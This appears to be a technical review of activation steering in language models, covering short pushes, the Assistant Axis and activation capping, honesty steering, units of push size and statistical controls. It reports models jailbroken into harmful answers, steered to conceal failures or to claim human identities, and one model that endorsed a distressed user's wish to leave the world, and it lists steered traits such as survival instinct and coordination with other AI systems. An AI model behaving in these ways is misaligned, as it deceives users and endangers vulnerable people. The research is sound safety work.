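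For each task, they used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered score on a general ability test. Pushing for only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of continuous steering and lost less accuracy, though continuous steering gave stronger control in some settings. In one example, pushing only on the last prompt token led OLMo 3 7B to begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. The mathematics tasks are stronger evidence that the effect persists, because the model had to work through the problem before writing the line whose format the push was meant to control.

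A short push can compensate for its brevity with strength. Zhu and Zhu derived the strength β at a single token j that should match a strength of λ at a set S of tokens:

β = λ × (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

If a later token gives 40% of its attention to the steered tokens and 8% to the last prompt token, steering all the steered tokens at strength 0.1 corresponds to steering the last prompt token alone at 0.5. This calculation assumes that the push does not change the attention weights. In OLMo 3 7B, the calculated strength matched the attention output more closely than the other strengths tried, on average over 100 examples. The text may still differ when the attention output matches at one step, because repeated pushes also change the tokens in between.

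The comparison may slightly favour short pushes. For steering by addition, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. Continuous steering might have done best at a strength between these, such as 0.3, which the search would have missed. They also pushed only toward the desired behaviour, so their results don't show whether a brief push works equally well away from it.

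The experiments also do not identify which route carries the effect, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge. An experiment with two conditions could test this. In one, the model would keep the pushed cache entries for the prompt but continue from the opening words of the unsteered answer. In the other, it would continue from the opening words of the steered answer, with the cache recomputed without the push. The condition that preserved more of the effect would indicate the more important route.

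### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful AI assistant, but users can talk them into playing other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an activation direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from editor to ghost, using five system prompts per role and 240 questions. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role. For each remaining role, they averaged the activations over all answer tokens. The axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the mean of the fully played roles, so its positive end corresponds to the assistant.

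To test the axis, the researchers added a multiple of it to the models' activations at a middle layer for every token. To test pushes away from the assistant, they gave the models 50 assistant-like roles, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?". Unsteered models usually still identified as an AI. When pushed away from the assistant, all three models took on a new identity more often. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, said its name was Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Under stronger pushes, Llama and Gemma produced mystical or theatrical prose.

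To test pushes toward the assistant, they used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. A positive push significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers, usually because the model redirected the request to something harmless. A negative push raised the rate slightly, and at high strengths it also degraded the text. The effect therefore reversed with the direction of the push, but the increase was smaller than the decrease, perhaps partly because the high starting rate left far less room to rise than to fall.

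Lu and colleagues then replaced addition with a floor, which they call activation capping. A floor at one layer had too little effect to be useful, so they applied it at several adjacent layers, each with its own axis. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The best settings cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a harmful rate of 80% would fall to about 32%.

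They chose the layers and the threshold τ by comparing scores on these same evaluations, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a new set of jailbreaks. For further validation, they used case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress became increasingly attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When they replayed the user's messages with the floor in place, the model recognised signs of serious distress.

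Anyone reproducing the method should check how τ is defined. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of projections from a data set consisting mostly of role-play, and report that the average assistant answer lies at about the same point. If the assistant is at the positive end, its average ought to be much higher than the 25th percentile. Counting percentiles down from the assistant end would resolve the discrepancy. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that threshold values calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

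Restoring the projection does not always restore the behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied Qwen 3 32B after long coding sessions had moved its activations away from the assistant end of the axis. Adding a push along that axis at layer 32 brought the projection back smoothly as the push got stronger, but the judged behaviour did not recover with it. The experiment used addition at one layer, so it does not show that a floor across several layers would also fail.

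### Pushing only the tokens that need it

A floor spares tokens that are already where the experimenter wants them. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared two operations of this selective kind with plain addition. They trained a logistic probe on 50 scenarios to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and used its decision boundary m as the threshold. Tokens with projections above m stay as they are. For those below it, one method sets the projection to a high target, and the other reflects it across m, with a multiplier that can carry it past the mirror point:

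h' = h + 2α(m − h · v)v

The farther a token is below the boundary, the farther the reflection moves it. Both methods push only toward the positive end.

In the main test, a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to conceal a failure it had supposedly committed, and a user then asked about it. A judge model scored the honesty of the answers from 0 to 100 across 112 such scenarios. A second test measured compassion, using 40 emotionally difficult messages and a prompt that told the model to be dismissive. Herbster and colleagues ran each method once on every token, including those in the prompt, and once on answer tokens alone.

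| Condition | Honesty: all tokens | Honesty: answer only | Compassion: all tokens | Compassion: answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75 | 38 | 78 | 62 |
| Target | 77 | 42 | 75 | 62 |
| Reflection | 62 | 42 | 71 | 62 |

Without steering, the models scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the malicious prompts, and 93 and 81 under benign ones. The choice of tokens affected honesty more than the choice of operation. With addition, pushing all tokens recovered 51 points, and pushing only the answer recovered 14. This is probably because the instruction to deceive remains intact in the cache when the prompt is not pushed. The result does not contradict Zhu and Zhu, whose short pushes included the last prompt token and were applied without a hostile system prompt.

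The two-point gap between target and addition is smaller than the uncertainty of about three points on each score. The operations differed more clearly in their side effects. Addition reduced performance on all three benchmarks of general ability and produced the most repetition over several turns of conversation. Reflection preserved ability best, and the target method did nearly as well except when steering Llama toward honesty. In that case, many tokens of ordinary, unrelated text had projections near or below m, so the method pushed them all the way to the target. A selective method leaves ordinary text alone only if that text lies on the right side of the threshold, and one can check this beforehand by projecting unrelated text onto the axis.

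Steering along the same honesty axis raised Llama's score on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with reflection. In the deception game Among Us, Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, who win by lying to the other players, the crewmates. The crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. The game result is weaker evidence about honesty than the benchmark, because the push may simply have made the impostors worse at the game. Reading their messages for admissions and lies would help separate the two explanations.

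## Measuring the push in standard deviations

The same coefficient can be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another, because activations differ in scale. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the standard deviation of unsteered activations along each of two models' axes before steering the models as they wrote stories. It was 1.69 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 0.045 in Gemma 4 31B, so a push of length 1 would move an OLMo activation by 0.6 standard deviations and a Gemma activation by 22. Stating the push in standard deviations removes this difference in scale, as long as readers know which activations were used to calculate the standard deviation.

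### Defining the unit

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model without steering on a chosen set of texts, and record activations at the layer where the push will act.
2. Project each activation onto the axis: p = h · v.
3. Compute the mean m and the standard deviation σ of these projections.
4. Push by a multiple k of σ: h' = h + kσv.

The dose, k, is the size of the push in standard deviations, and its sign gives the direction. In a constructed example, five unsteered projections are 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation (σ) is 2.24, so a dose of +2 adds 4.47 to a projection. A token with a projection of 5 starts 0.45σ below the mean and ends at 9.47, 1.55σ above it.

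The formula requires v to have length one. If v has length 5, the standard deviation of the projections is five times too large and the vector it multiplies is five times too long, so the push is 25 times stronger than intended. The mistake is visible in logged projections, because steering should change the projection at each token by kσ.

### Inference-time intervention

An early method to use this unit was inference-time intervention. Li and colleagues applied it to the outputs of single attention heads, before the model adds them to the residual stream. They ranked the heads of LLaMA-7B by the accuracy of their truthfulness probes on held-out pairs, and pushed only the top K. The output x of each chosen head became

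x' = x + ασθ

where θ is that head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ. The probes chose the heads, but in most experiments θ was the difference between the means for true and false answers, which steered better than the probe's weights.

Li and colleagues had no theory for setting α and K, so they tried a range of values on 81 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by always answering "I have no comment", so their main measure multiplied the truthfulness score by an informativeness score. As α increased, this product rose and then fell. They chose α = 15 and K = 48, which meant steering 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.

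| Model | True × informative | True | Loss on web text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca, steered | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna, steered | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 | 1.41 |

The well-known rise from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca is thus in the product, not in truthfulness alone. The last two columns show the side effects of steering. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, and the KL divergence measures how far steering changed the next-token probabilities. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by about 38% in LLaMA-7B and doubled in Vicuna. Vicuna's informativeness also fell, from about 93% to 84%.

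For LLaMA-7B, the researchers found the directions from 5% of the questions. Putting a similar number of examples in the prompt worked better than steering alone, with a product of 49.5%, and combining the two methods gave 51.4%. With the same directions and settings, steering also raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other question sets.

These figures are dated. The models are from 2023, and two classifiers built on GPT-3 graded the answers. A human check found that the classifiers slightly overestimated truthfulness. Later work has kept standard deviations as the unit, and the experiments also show some of the unit's limits.

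Setting α = 15 pushes each of 48 heads by 15σ, and the pushes add up in the residual stream, so α alone does not describe the whole intervention. When Li and colleagues steered every head instead, the best α was 5 and the product reached only 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for 48 heads at α = 20. A large multiple also does not guarantee a large effect. Pushes of 20σ along random directions in the heads gave a product of 31.2%, compared with 30.5% without steering.

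### Which activations σ comes from

σ is not a fixed property of a model, or even of an axis. It depends on the classes of text, the token positions and the layer.

Take a constructed case with two classes of equal size, truthful and untruthful. Projections have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class means are 2 apart. Pooling the classes adds the spread between them:

σ²(pooled) = σ²(within) + (D/2)²

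where D is the distance between the class means along the axis. Here the pooled variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the pooled σ is 1.41. A "3σ" push has length 3 if σ comes from one class and 4.24 if it comes from both.

The gap between the pooled σ and the within-class σ grows as the class means move apart. With the means 4 apart, the pooled σ is 2.24, and a push of 3σ has length 6.71. An experimenter who steers several behaviours by the same number of pooled σ therefore pushes harder along the axes with better-separated classes. Part of any difference in effect may come from that harder push, a problem the within-class σ avoids.

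The formula also implies that D can never exceed two pooled standard deviations. Li and colleagues pooled true and false answers, which are nearly equal in number in TruthfulQA. At α = 15, they therefore moved each chosen head's activation by more than seven times the distance between its average for true answers and its average for false ones. This is much further than needed to make an activation for a false answer resemble one for a true answer.

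The size of σ also depends on which tokens it is measured at. Li and colleagues measured it at the last token of complete answers but pushed while the model was writing every token. The spread may be larger or smaller in the middle of a sentence, so a push of 15σ by their measure may be fewer or more standard deviations there. Averaging over tokens before computing σ makes it smaller, because differences between tokens partly cancel. Outliers make it larger. In many models, the first token of a text has a far longer activation vector than the others, and including it can dominate the result.

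The following constructed cases all start from a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

| Activations used | σ | Length of a "3σ" push |
|---|---|---|
| One class, one token per text | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Both classes, means 2 apart | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| One class, averages of four unrelated tokens | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| One class, with 1 activation in 100 shifted by 50 | 5.07 | 15.2 |

The strongest of these pushes is ten times the weakest, yet a paper could report each as 3σ. Neighbouring tokens are usually related, so averaging real tokens would reduce σ by less than half.

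The choice of tokens can also change the axis itself. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, replaced the last token with averages over the last several tokens, both for ranking the heads and for computing the directions. A σ measured on the old axis would not apply to the new one. In Llama 2 7B, averaging raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 40.75% to 50.19%. They chose the numbers of tokens, four for the probes and six for the directions, by trying combinations and comparing this same accuracy, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

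σ has to be measured at the layer where the push is applied. The scale of the residual stream changes with depth, so if σ comes from a different layer, the size of the push relative to the activations' normal variation is unknown.

### Converting between units

Researchers also measure pushes by a raw coefficient, by the distance between class means, or as a fraction of the activation's length (its norm). In the constructed case with class means 2 apart, suppose the average activation has a norm of 100. A push of length 6 is then:

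| Unit | Length of one unit | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw length along v | 1 | 6 |
| Within-class σ | 1 | 6 |
| Pooled σ | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Distance between class means | 2 | 3 |
| Activation norm | 100 | 6% |

In contrastive activation addition, the raw coefficient often multiplies the unscaled difference between the class means, so a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the distance between them. This unit is intuitive because it would turn an average negative example into an average positive one along the axis. But it ignores how spread out the activations are, and if the classes overlap heavily, that distance may be only a small fraction of σ.

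Within a layer, Raj's rescaled vectors all have the same length, m. To compare layers and models, Raj divides the length of the push by r, the average norm of unsteered activations:

η = |α|m / r

At η = 0.20, for example, the push is a fifth as long as the average activation. Raj's unit gives every token the same push. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) instead scales the push to the norm of each token's activation, so tokens with longer activations get longer pushes.

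The norm fraction η predicts general damage fairly well. Across 56 steering conditions in Raj's study, its rank correlation with the increase in loss on Wikipedia text was 0.82. It is less useful for predicting how much a push changes behaviour. When Raj steered one behaviour at η = 0.20 and measured the others, the probability of the matching answer changed by an average of about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and by between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths tested.

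To convert σ into a norm fraction, one needs to know how much of the activations' variation lies along the axis. The simplest assumption is that activations average zero and vary equally in every dimension. Their squared norm is then divided evenly among the d dimensions, which gives

σ = r / √d and kσ / r = k / √d

In a constructed example with a norm of 100 and 5,120 dimensions, σ is about 1.4. A push of 4σ is 5.6% of the norm, and a push of 32σ is about 45%.

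Real axes depart from this for two reasons. First, the mean activation is not zero. Every activation includes a part common to all tokens, which increases the norm but not the spread. If the norm is 100 and the common part has length 80, the varying part has length only 60 (since 80² + 60² = 100²). σ then falls to 0.84, and 32σ falls to 27% of the norm.

The other reason usually matters more. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the axis can lie along either kind. If the variance were spread equally, each of the 5,120 directions would have 0.02% of it. An axis with 2% of the variance would have a σ of 14, and a push of 4σ would be 57% of the norm. An axis with a hundredth of the equal share would have a σ of 0.14, and a push of 4σ would be 0.6% of the norm. The same push in σ can therefore differ a hundredfold as a fraction of the norm, so the conversion formula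 can't replace measuring both.

Neither unit is enough alone, because σ compares the push with the natural variation along this axis, while the norm fraction compares it with the size of the whole activation. A push of 30σ that is 2% of the norm is extreme along the axis, but later layers may hardly respond to it. If a push of 2σ is 40% of the norm, it changes the activation a lot even though it stays within the usual range along the axis. Reporting both units shows which case applies.

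### Leaving the range of natural activations

A push of +4σ moves an average activation to a projection that few activations reach without steering. If projections follow a normal distribution, about one in 16,000 lies 4σ or more from the mean in either direction. Real projections can have much longer tails. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, we can guarantee only that at most 1/k² of projections lie kσ or more from the mean, which is one in 16 at 4σ.

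Where a token ends up depends on where it started as well as on the size of the push. A token that starts at −2σ and receives +4σ lands at +2σ, well within the ordinary range. The share of steered tokens that land outside, say, the middle 99% of unsteered projections is therefore more informative than the size of the push alone. This share can differ between +k and −k when the projections are skewed, so one sign may push tokens out of the ordinary range at a smaller k than the other.

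An activation can also be unnatural even when its projection looks ordinary. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Activations at 2 on the first coordinate average about 1.8 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Pushing an activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0) moves it only 2 standard deviations along the first coordinate, but leaves the second 1.8 below that average, which is 4.1 times the 0.44 standard deviation.

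The push at which a model's text breaks down has to be measured for each model. In the story-writing study, Gemma's text broke down from 8σ, while OLMo's stayed mostly intact up to 32σ, so a limit such as "stay below 5σ" would not transfer from one model to the next.

### In-distribution steering

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate limit on the push for every token. The method pushes the activation as far as possible toward the target behaviour while keeping it within the range typical of that behaviour.

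They sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour without steering, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. The steering vector v is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, without rescaling. They then use principal component analysis to keep only the components that together explain 40% of the variance, because distances in thousands of dimensions are hard to estimate from limited data.

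In this reduced space they use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group in units of the group's own spread, allowing for correlations. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of this distance. Let u be the token's position relative to the centre of the positive class and w the steering vector, both rescaled so that the class has unit spread in every direction. The largest permitted coefficient α solves

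‖u + αw‖² = ε²

This is a quadratic equation in α, and the method takes the larger solution. If no push along v can bring the token within the limit, the equation has no solution, and the method takes the α that brings the token closest, −(u · w)/‖w‖².

In a constructed two-dimensional example, the positive class is centred on (2, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and v is (1, 0). 95% of the class lies within 2.45 of the centre.

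| Token starts at | Push | Token ends at |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | +5.45 | (4.45, 0) |
| (−1, 2) | +4.41 | (3.41, 2) |
| (−1, 3) | +3.00 | (2, 3) |
| (5, 0) | −0.55 | (4.45, 0) |

Tokens that are already unusual in the other direction get a shorter push. The token at (−1, 3) cannot reach the permitted region, so it stops at the closest point. The token at (5, 0) is already too far along, so the method pulls it back.

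Vogels and colleagues apply this at every layer where v separates the two sets of prompts well enough (an F1 score above 0.7). They tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three open-ended tasks: refusal, hallucination and a preference for immediate reward. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour. A positive score is the share of failures that steering corrected, so going from 40% to 70% success would score 0.5. A negative score is the share of successes it spoiled. The comparison included contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths and MERA, a method that sets its strength from a probe's output. Averaging their results over the models gives:

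| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-distribution steering had the strongest effect, with only slightly higher perplexity than the fixed pushes. But on refusal, a fixed coefficient of 1 averaged 0.84, almost as high as in-distribution steering's 0.86. On the same task, MERA's text degenerated into fragments and repeated words in several models.

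In-distribution steering may outperform fixed pushes partly because it pushes more in total, and not only because it adapts to each token. In Gemma 2 2B, its coefficient averaged 0.12 to 0.33 over all layers and tokens, depending on the task, compared with 0.08 for the fixed coefficient of 1. Testing a fixed push with the same average would show how much the adaptation contributes.

"In distribution" also has a narrower meaning here than it suggests, because the method checks only the retained components and leaves the other 60% of the variance unchecked. If only a tenth of v's length lies within those components, the formula permits a push about ten times as long as it would if all of v did, and most of that push is in directions the method doesn't limit. The reference activations also come from the last token of each prompt, although the method steers tokens in the answers too.

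Another drawback for experiments that push both ways is that each token gets its own push, and swapping the two classes to reverse the direction does not give equal and opposite pushes. The distance check can still help an experimenter choose a fixed dose. They can compute it for activations pushed by +kσ and −kσ, compare these with all unsteered activations, and keep k small enough that most tokens stay within range under both signs.

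### Standard deviations of the dose and of the outcome

Papers on steering also report standard deviations of scores, which are unrelated to σ. In the first section's constructed example, nine prompts gained an average of 1 point, and the standard deviation of the gains was 1.22 points. If the push had been 3σ, then a push of three standard deviations would have had an effect of 0.82 standard deviations. The first figure is the size of the push divided by σ, the standard deviation of projections inside the model. The second is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across prompts, which is one of the standardised effect sizes used to judge outcomes. Doubling the push would double the first figure by definition, but the second could rise, fall or stay the same.

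Physicists use "three sigma" in yet another sense, for a result three standard errors from zero. The gain in the example is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is a separate measure from the size of the push.

Li and colleagues report that at a steering strength of α = 20, the product of truthfulness and informativeness averaged 42.3%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points over five runs. The unsteered score barely varied, because the model always chose the most probable next token. The spread under steering therefore probably reflects which questions were used to find the heads and directions in each run. It doesn't measure how far the push moved the activations. Writing σ only for projections, and giving outcome spreads in the units of the score, avoids confusing the two kinds of standard deviation.

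### What to report

Jung and colleagues give a nearly complete account of their unit. They computed σ from 300 stories per model, using the activation at the end of each story's first event, at layer 27 in OLMo and layer 41 in Gemma. They state that v has length one, print σ to ten decimal places, and say that they pushed the last prompt token and every token after it. Another team could rebuild the same push from this. To reproduce a dose, and compare it with doses in other studies, readers need:

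- the model, the layer, and whether the push acts on the residual stream or on individual heads;
- how the experimenter built v, which end is positive, and confirmation that its length is one;
- the texts behind σ, how many there were, which token positions they contributed, and whether σ is within one class or pooled;
- the values of σ and of the mean projection, as plain numbers;
- the distance between the class means along v, and the average norm of unsteered activations at that layer;
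- every value of k tried, with its sign, and the tokens, layers and heads that received the push;
- the share of steered activations that ended outside the unsteered range, separately for each sign.

Most of this fits in a few lines, as in this constructed example: "We added kσv to the residual stream after block 20 of 40, at every token, with k = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. σ is 1.70, pooled over 150 truthful and 150 untruthful answers at their last token. The within-class σ is 1.20, the class means are 2.40 apart, and the average norm is 100." A reader can calculate from these numbers that the strongest push has length 6.8, which is 5.7 within-class standard deviations, 2.8 times the distance between the class means and 6.8% of the average norm.

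## Controls and the scoring of outputs

Steering can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the axis. The steering code may alter the model even when the push is zero, or any push of the same size may have the same effect. Experimenters test such explanations by repeating the experiment with a different push that shares some features with the original.

| Control | What it shares with the steered run | Explanation it rules out |
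|---|---|---|
| Dose of zero | Code, prompts, random seeds | The steering code itself changes the output |
| Random direction | The length of the push | Any push this long has the effect |
| Direction from shuffled labels | The length, the examples and the method behind the axis | Any direction built from these examples has the effect |
| Direction matched on KL divergence | The disturbance to unrelated text | Any push this disruptive has the effect |

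### A dose of zero

The baseline should run through the same code as the steered answers, with the dose set to zero. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, needed this control because the original answers came from a commercial service and the steered ones from a local copy of the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. The study measured how often the model replied with a clarifying question. The hosted model did so on 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. At a dose of zero, the local copy did so on 40% of the 50 test prompts. The switch to a local copy therefore cannot explain why the rate rose from 0% at the strongest negative dose to 86% at the strongest positive one.

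Some steering methods disturb the model even at a dose of zero. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) steers through an inexact sparse reconstruction of the activations. The paper therefore compares each steered output with the output of the same reconstruction at a dose of zero, and reports the disturbance from the reconstruction separately. Comparing with the unmodified model would count that disturbance as part of the steering effect.

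### Random directions of equal length

To make a random direction, the experimenter draws a number from a standard normal distribution for each dimension independently, then rescales the resulting vector to the length of the steering vector. With thousands of dimensions, such a direction is almost perpendicular to the axis. Its cosine similarity with the axis has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, which is 0.014 for d = 5,120.

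Steering along a random direction is a weak control, because most directions hardly affect the output. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering changed the gap between a model's logits for "Yes" and "No". In four models, their steering axis changed it 8 to 40 times as much as a random vector of the same length. A random vector may therefore leave the behaviour unchanged only because it has very little effect on the model at all.

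The same problem affects controls for removing a component. When Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question axis from the activations at every layer, the number of replies that asked a clarifying question fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. In a second run, with the construction and test prompts exchanged, it fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so the behaviour can survive changes in wording. But removal subtracts the projection, and an activation's projection on a random direction is usually tiny. For an activation with 8,192 dimensions and a length of 12.1, the median at the layer that supplied the axis, the projection would typically be about 0.13. Removing the random direction therefore probably changed the activations much less than removing the axis did, even though the two directions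 had equal length.

### Directions from shuffled labels

A stronger control is to rebuild the axis from the same pairs after swapping the positive and negative labels in each pair with probability one half. The new axis comes from the same examples and procedure, and is rescaled to the length of the original. If it steers as well as the real axis, the labels contributed little to the effect.

However, shuffling the labels often leaves much of the original direction in place. The four paired differences from the earlier PCA example, (3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1) and (3, −1), average (3, 0). Swapping the labels of the last pair changes its difference to (−3, 1) and the average to (1.5, 0.5). The new average is shorter, but its cosine similarity with the original is 0.95, and rescaling restores the length.

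Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, derived how much of the original direction to expect. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the unit vector along the real average. The cosine between a shuffled direction and the real one has a standard deviation of about

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of this formula, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. For an axis against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real axis.

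When a shuffled direction does as well as the axis, the experimenter should check whether the two directions are nearly the same. Reversing exactly half of the pairs should help, because it cancels the average difference. Luo and colleagues did this in a later test, reversing eight pairs in every block of 16.

### Directions matched on KL divergence

The remaining control matches pushes by how much they disturb the model on unrelated text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with steering, q:

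KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If steering changes a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 71–29, the KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.50/0.71) + 0.5 log(0.50/0.29) = 0.097.

To match a control, the experimenter measures the average KL divergence that the real push causes on neutral prompts, then adjusts the strength of the random push until it causes the same amount. For small pushes of length c along v, the average divergence κ is approximately

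κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. Because κ grows with the square of c, raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 takes a push about ten times as long. Two pushes of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so they may not be comparable doses. After matching on κ, any remaining difference in effect depends on how well each direction lines up with the behaviour.

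The match holds only for the chosen prompts and tokens. Luo and colleagues used neutral prompts and a span of 16 tokens, and kept κ between 0.09 and 0.11. The prompts need to come from outside the behavioural test, because matching on the test's own prompts would remove part of the effect being studied.

Steering along a random direction as a control can also break the model. Dong and colleagues strengthened two random directions in each of four models, aiming to change the gap between "Yes" and "No" as much as the axis did. Four of the eight directions made the model give the same answer to every question before reaching that target. The other four reached it but left the threshold for answering "Yes" roughly unchanged, whereas the axis lowered it.

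### How many control directions

An experimenter with one random direction cannot tell whether it is typical. Jung and colleagues, whose single random direction itself shifted outputs by 7 to 8 percentage points at high doses, call it a limited control. With many directions, one can ask how often a control matches or beats the axis. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of control directions and b is the number with an effect at least as large as the axis's. The 1 in each part counts the axis itself, since the calculation assumes that it is just another draw from the same family. Even when the axis beats every control, p cannot fall below 1/(1 + B).

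| Control directions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.010 |
| 320 | 0.003 |

With 20 control directions, the axis must outperform all of them for p to fall below 0.05. If exactly one does better, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

Comparing the axis with several families of controls requires more draws from each family. Luo and colleagues used three families and a threshold of 0.01, and corrected for the number of families by multiplying the smallest p-value by three. Their first run used 100 directions per family, so the corrected p-value could not go below 3/101, or 0.030, and no result could have passed. The final audit used 320 directions per family, all matched on KL divergence. It measured the change in the logit gap between two fixed answers to 128 questions, and the real axis moved the gap by 4.23.

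| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls above the axis | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

One of the 20 matched random directions had more than half the effect of the axis, so the impression from a single random control would have depended heavily on which direction was drawn. The axis also failed the shuffled-label test, in which four directions had larger effects. All four had cosines of at least 0.80 with the axis, so this failure is only weak evidence against it and shows that a direction close to the axis works about as well.

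A failed test is also hard to interpret if nothing could pass it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the full procedure on an axis that should clearly work, which makes a model continue English text in French. This axis passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### How far a model can be steered before it loses other abilities

Raj combined these controls with a limit on side effects. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

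For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the qualifying dose with the largest gain. A dose qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy showed a loss no greater than a set limit (1, 3 or 5 percentage points) on each of three benchmarks. These were MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the plausible continuation of an everyday scene). If no dose qualified, the setting was zero. This produced 109 distinct nonzero settings, which Raj froze before testing them on new questions.

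On those questions, the probability of the target answer moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions used to choose the settings, so that choice hardly inflated the estimate. But the 109 settings use only 28 steering vectors, so the interval is too narrow if its calculation treats the settings as independent.

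Raj compared each setting with 20 directions of each control type.

| Control | Mean gain | Settings where the axis beat at least 19 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 73% |
| Random, matched KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they appear. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its reverse, and the two have roughly opposite effects, so the average would be close to zero even if every control changed the behaviour a lot. The last column is more informative because it depends on the size of each control's effect. By chance, the axis would beat at least 19 of 20 controls less than 10% of the time. The lower figure for shuffled labels is to be expected if some of those directions closely resembled the axis.

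A setting passed if, on new questions, its behavioural gain was still clearly above zero and its losses on all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limits. Settings met the behavioural condition more reliably than the benchmark condition.

| Loss budget | Nonzero settings | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

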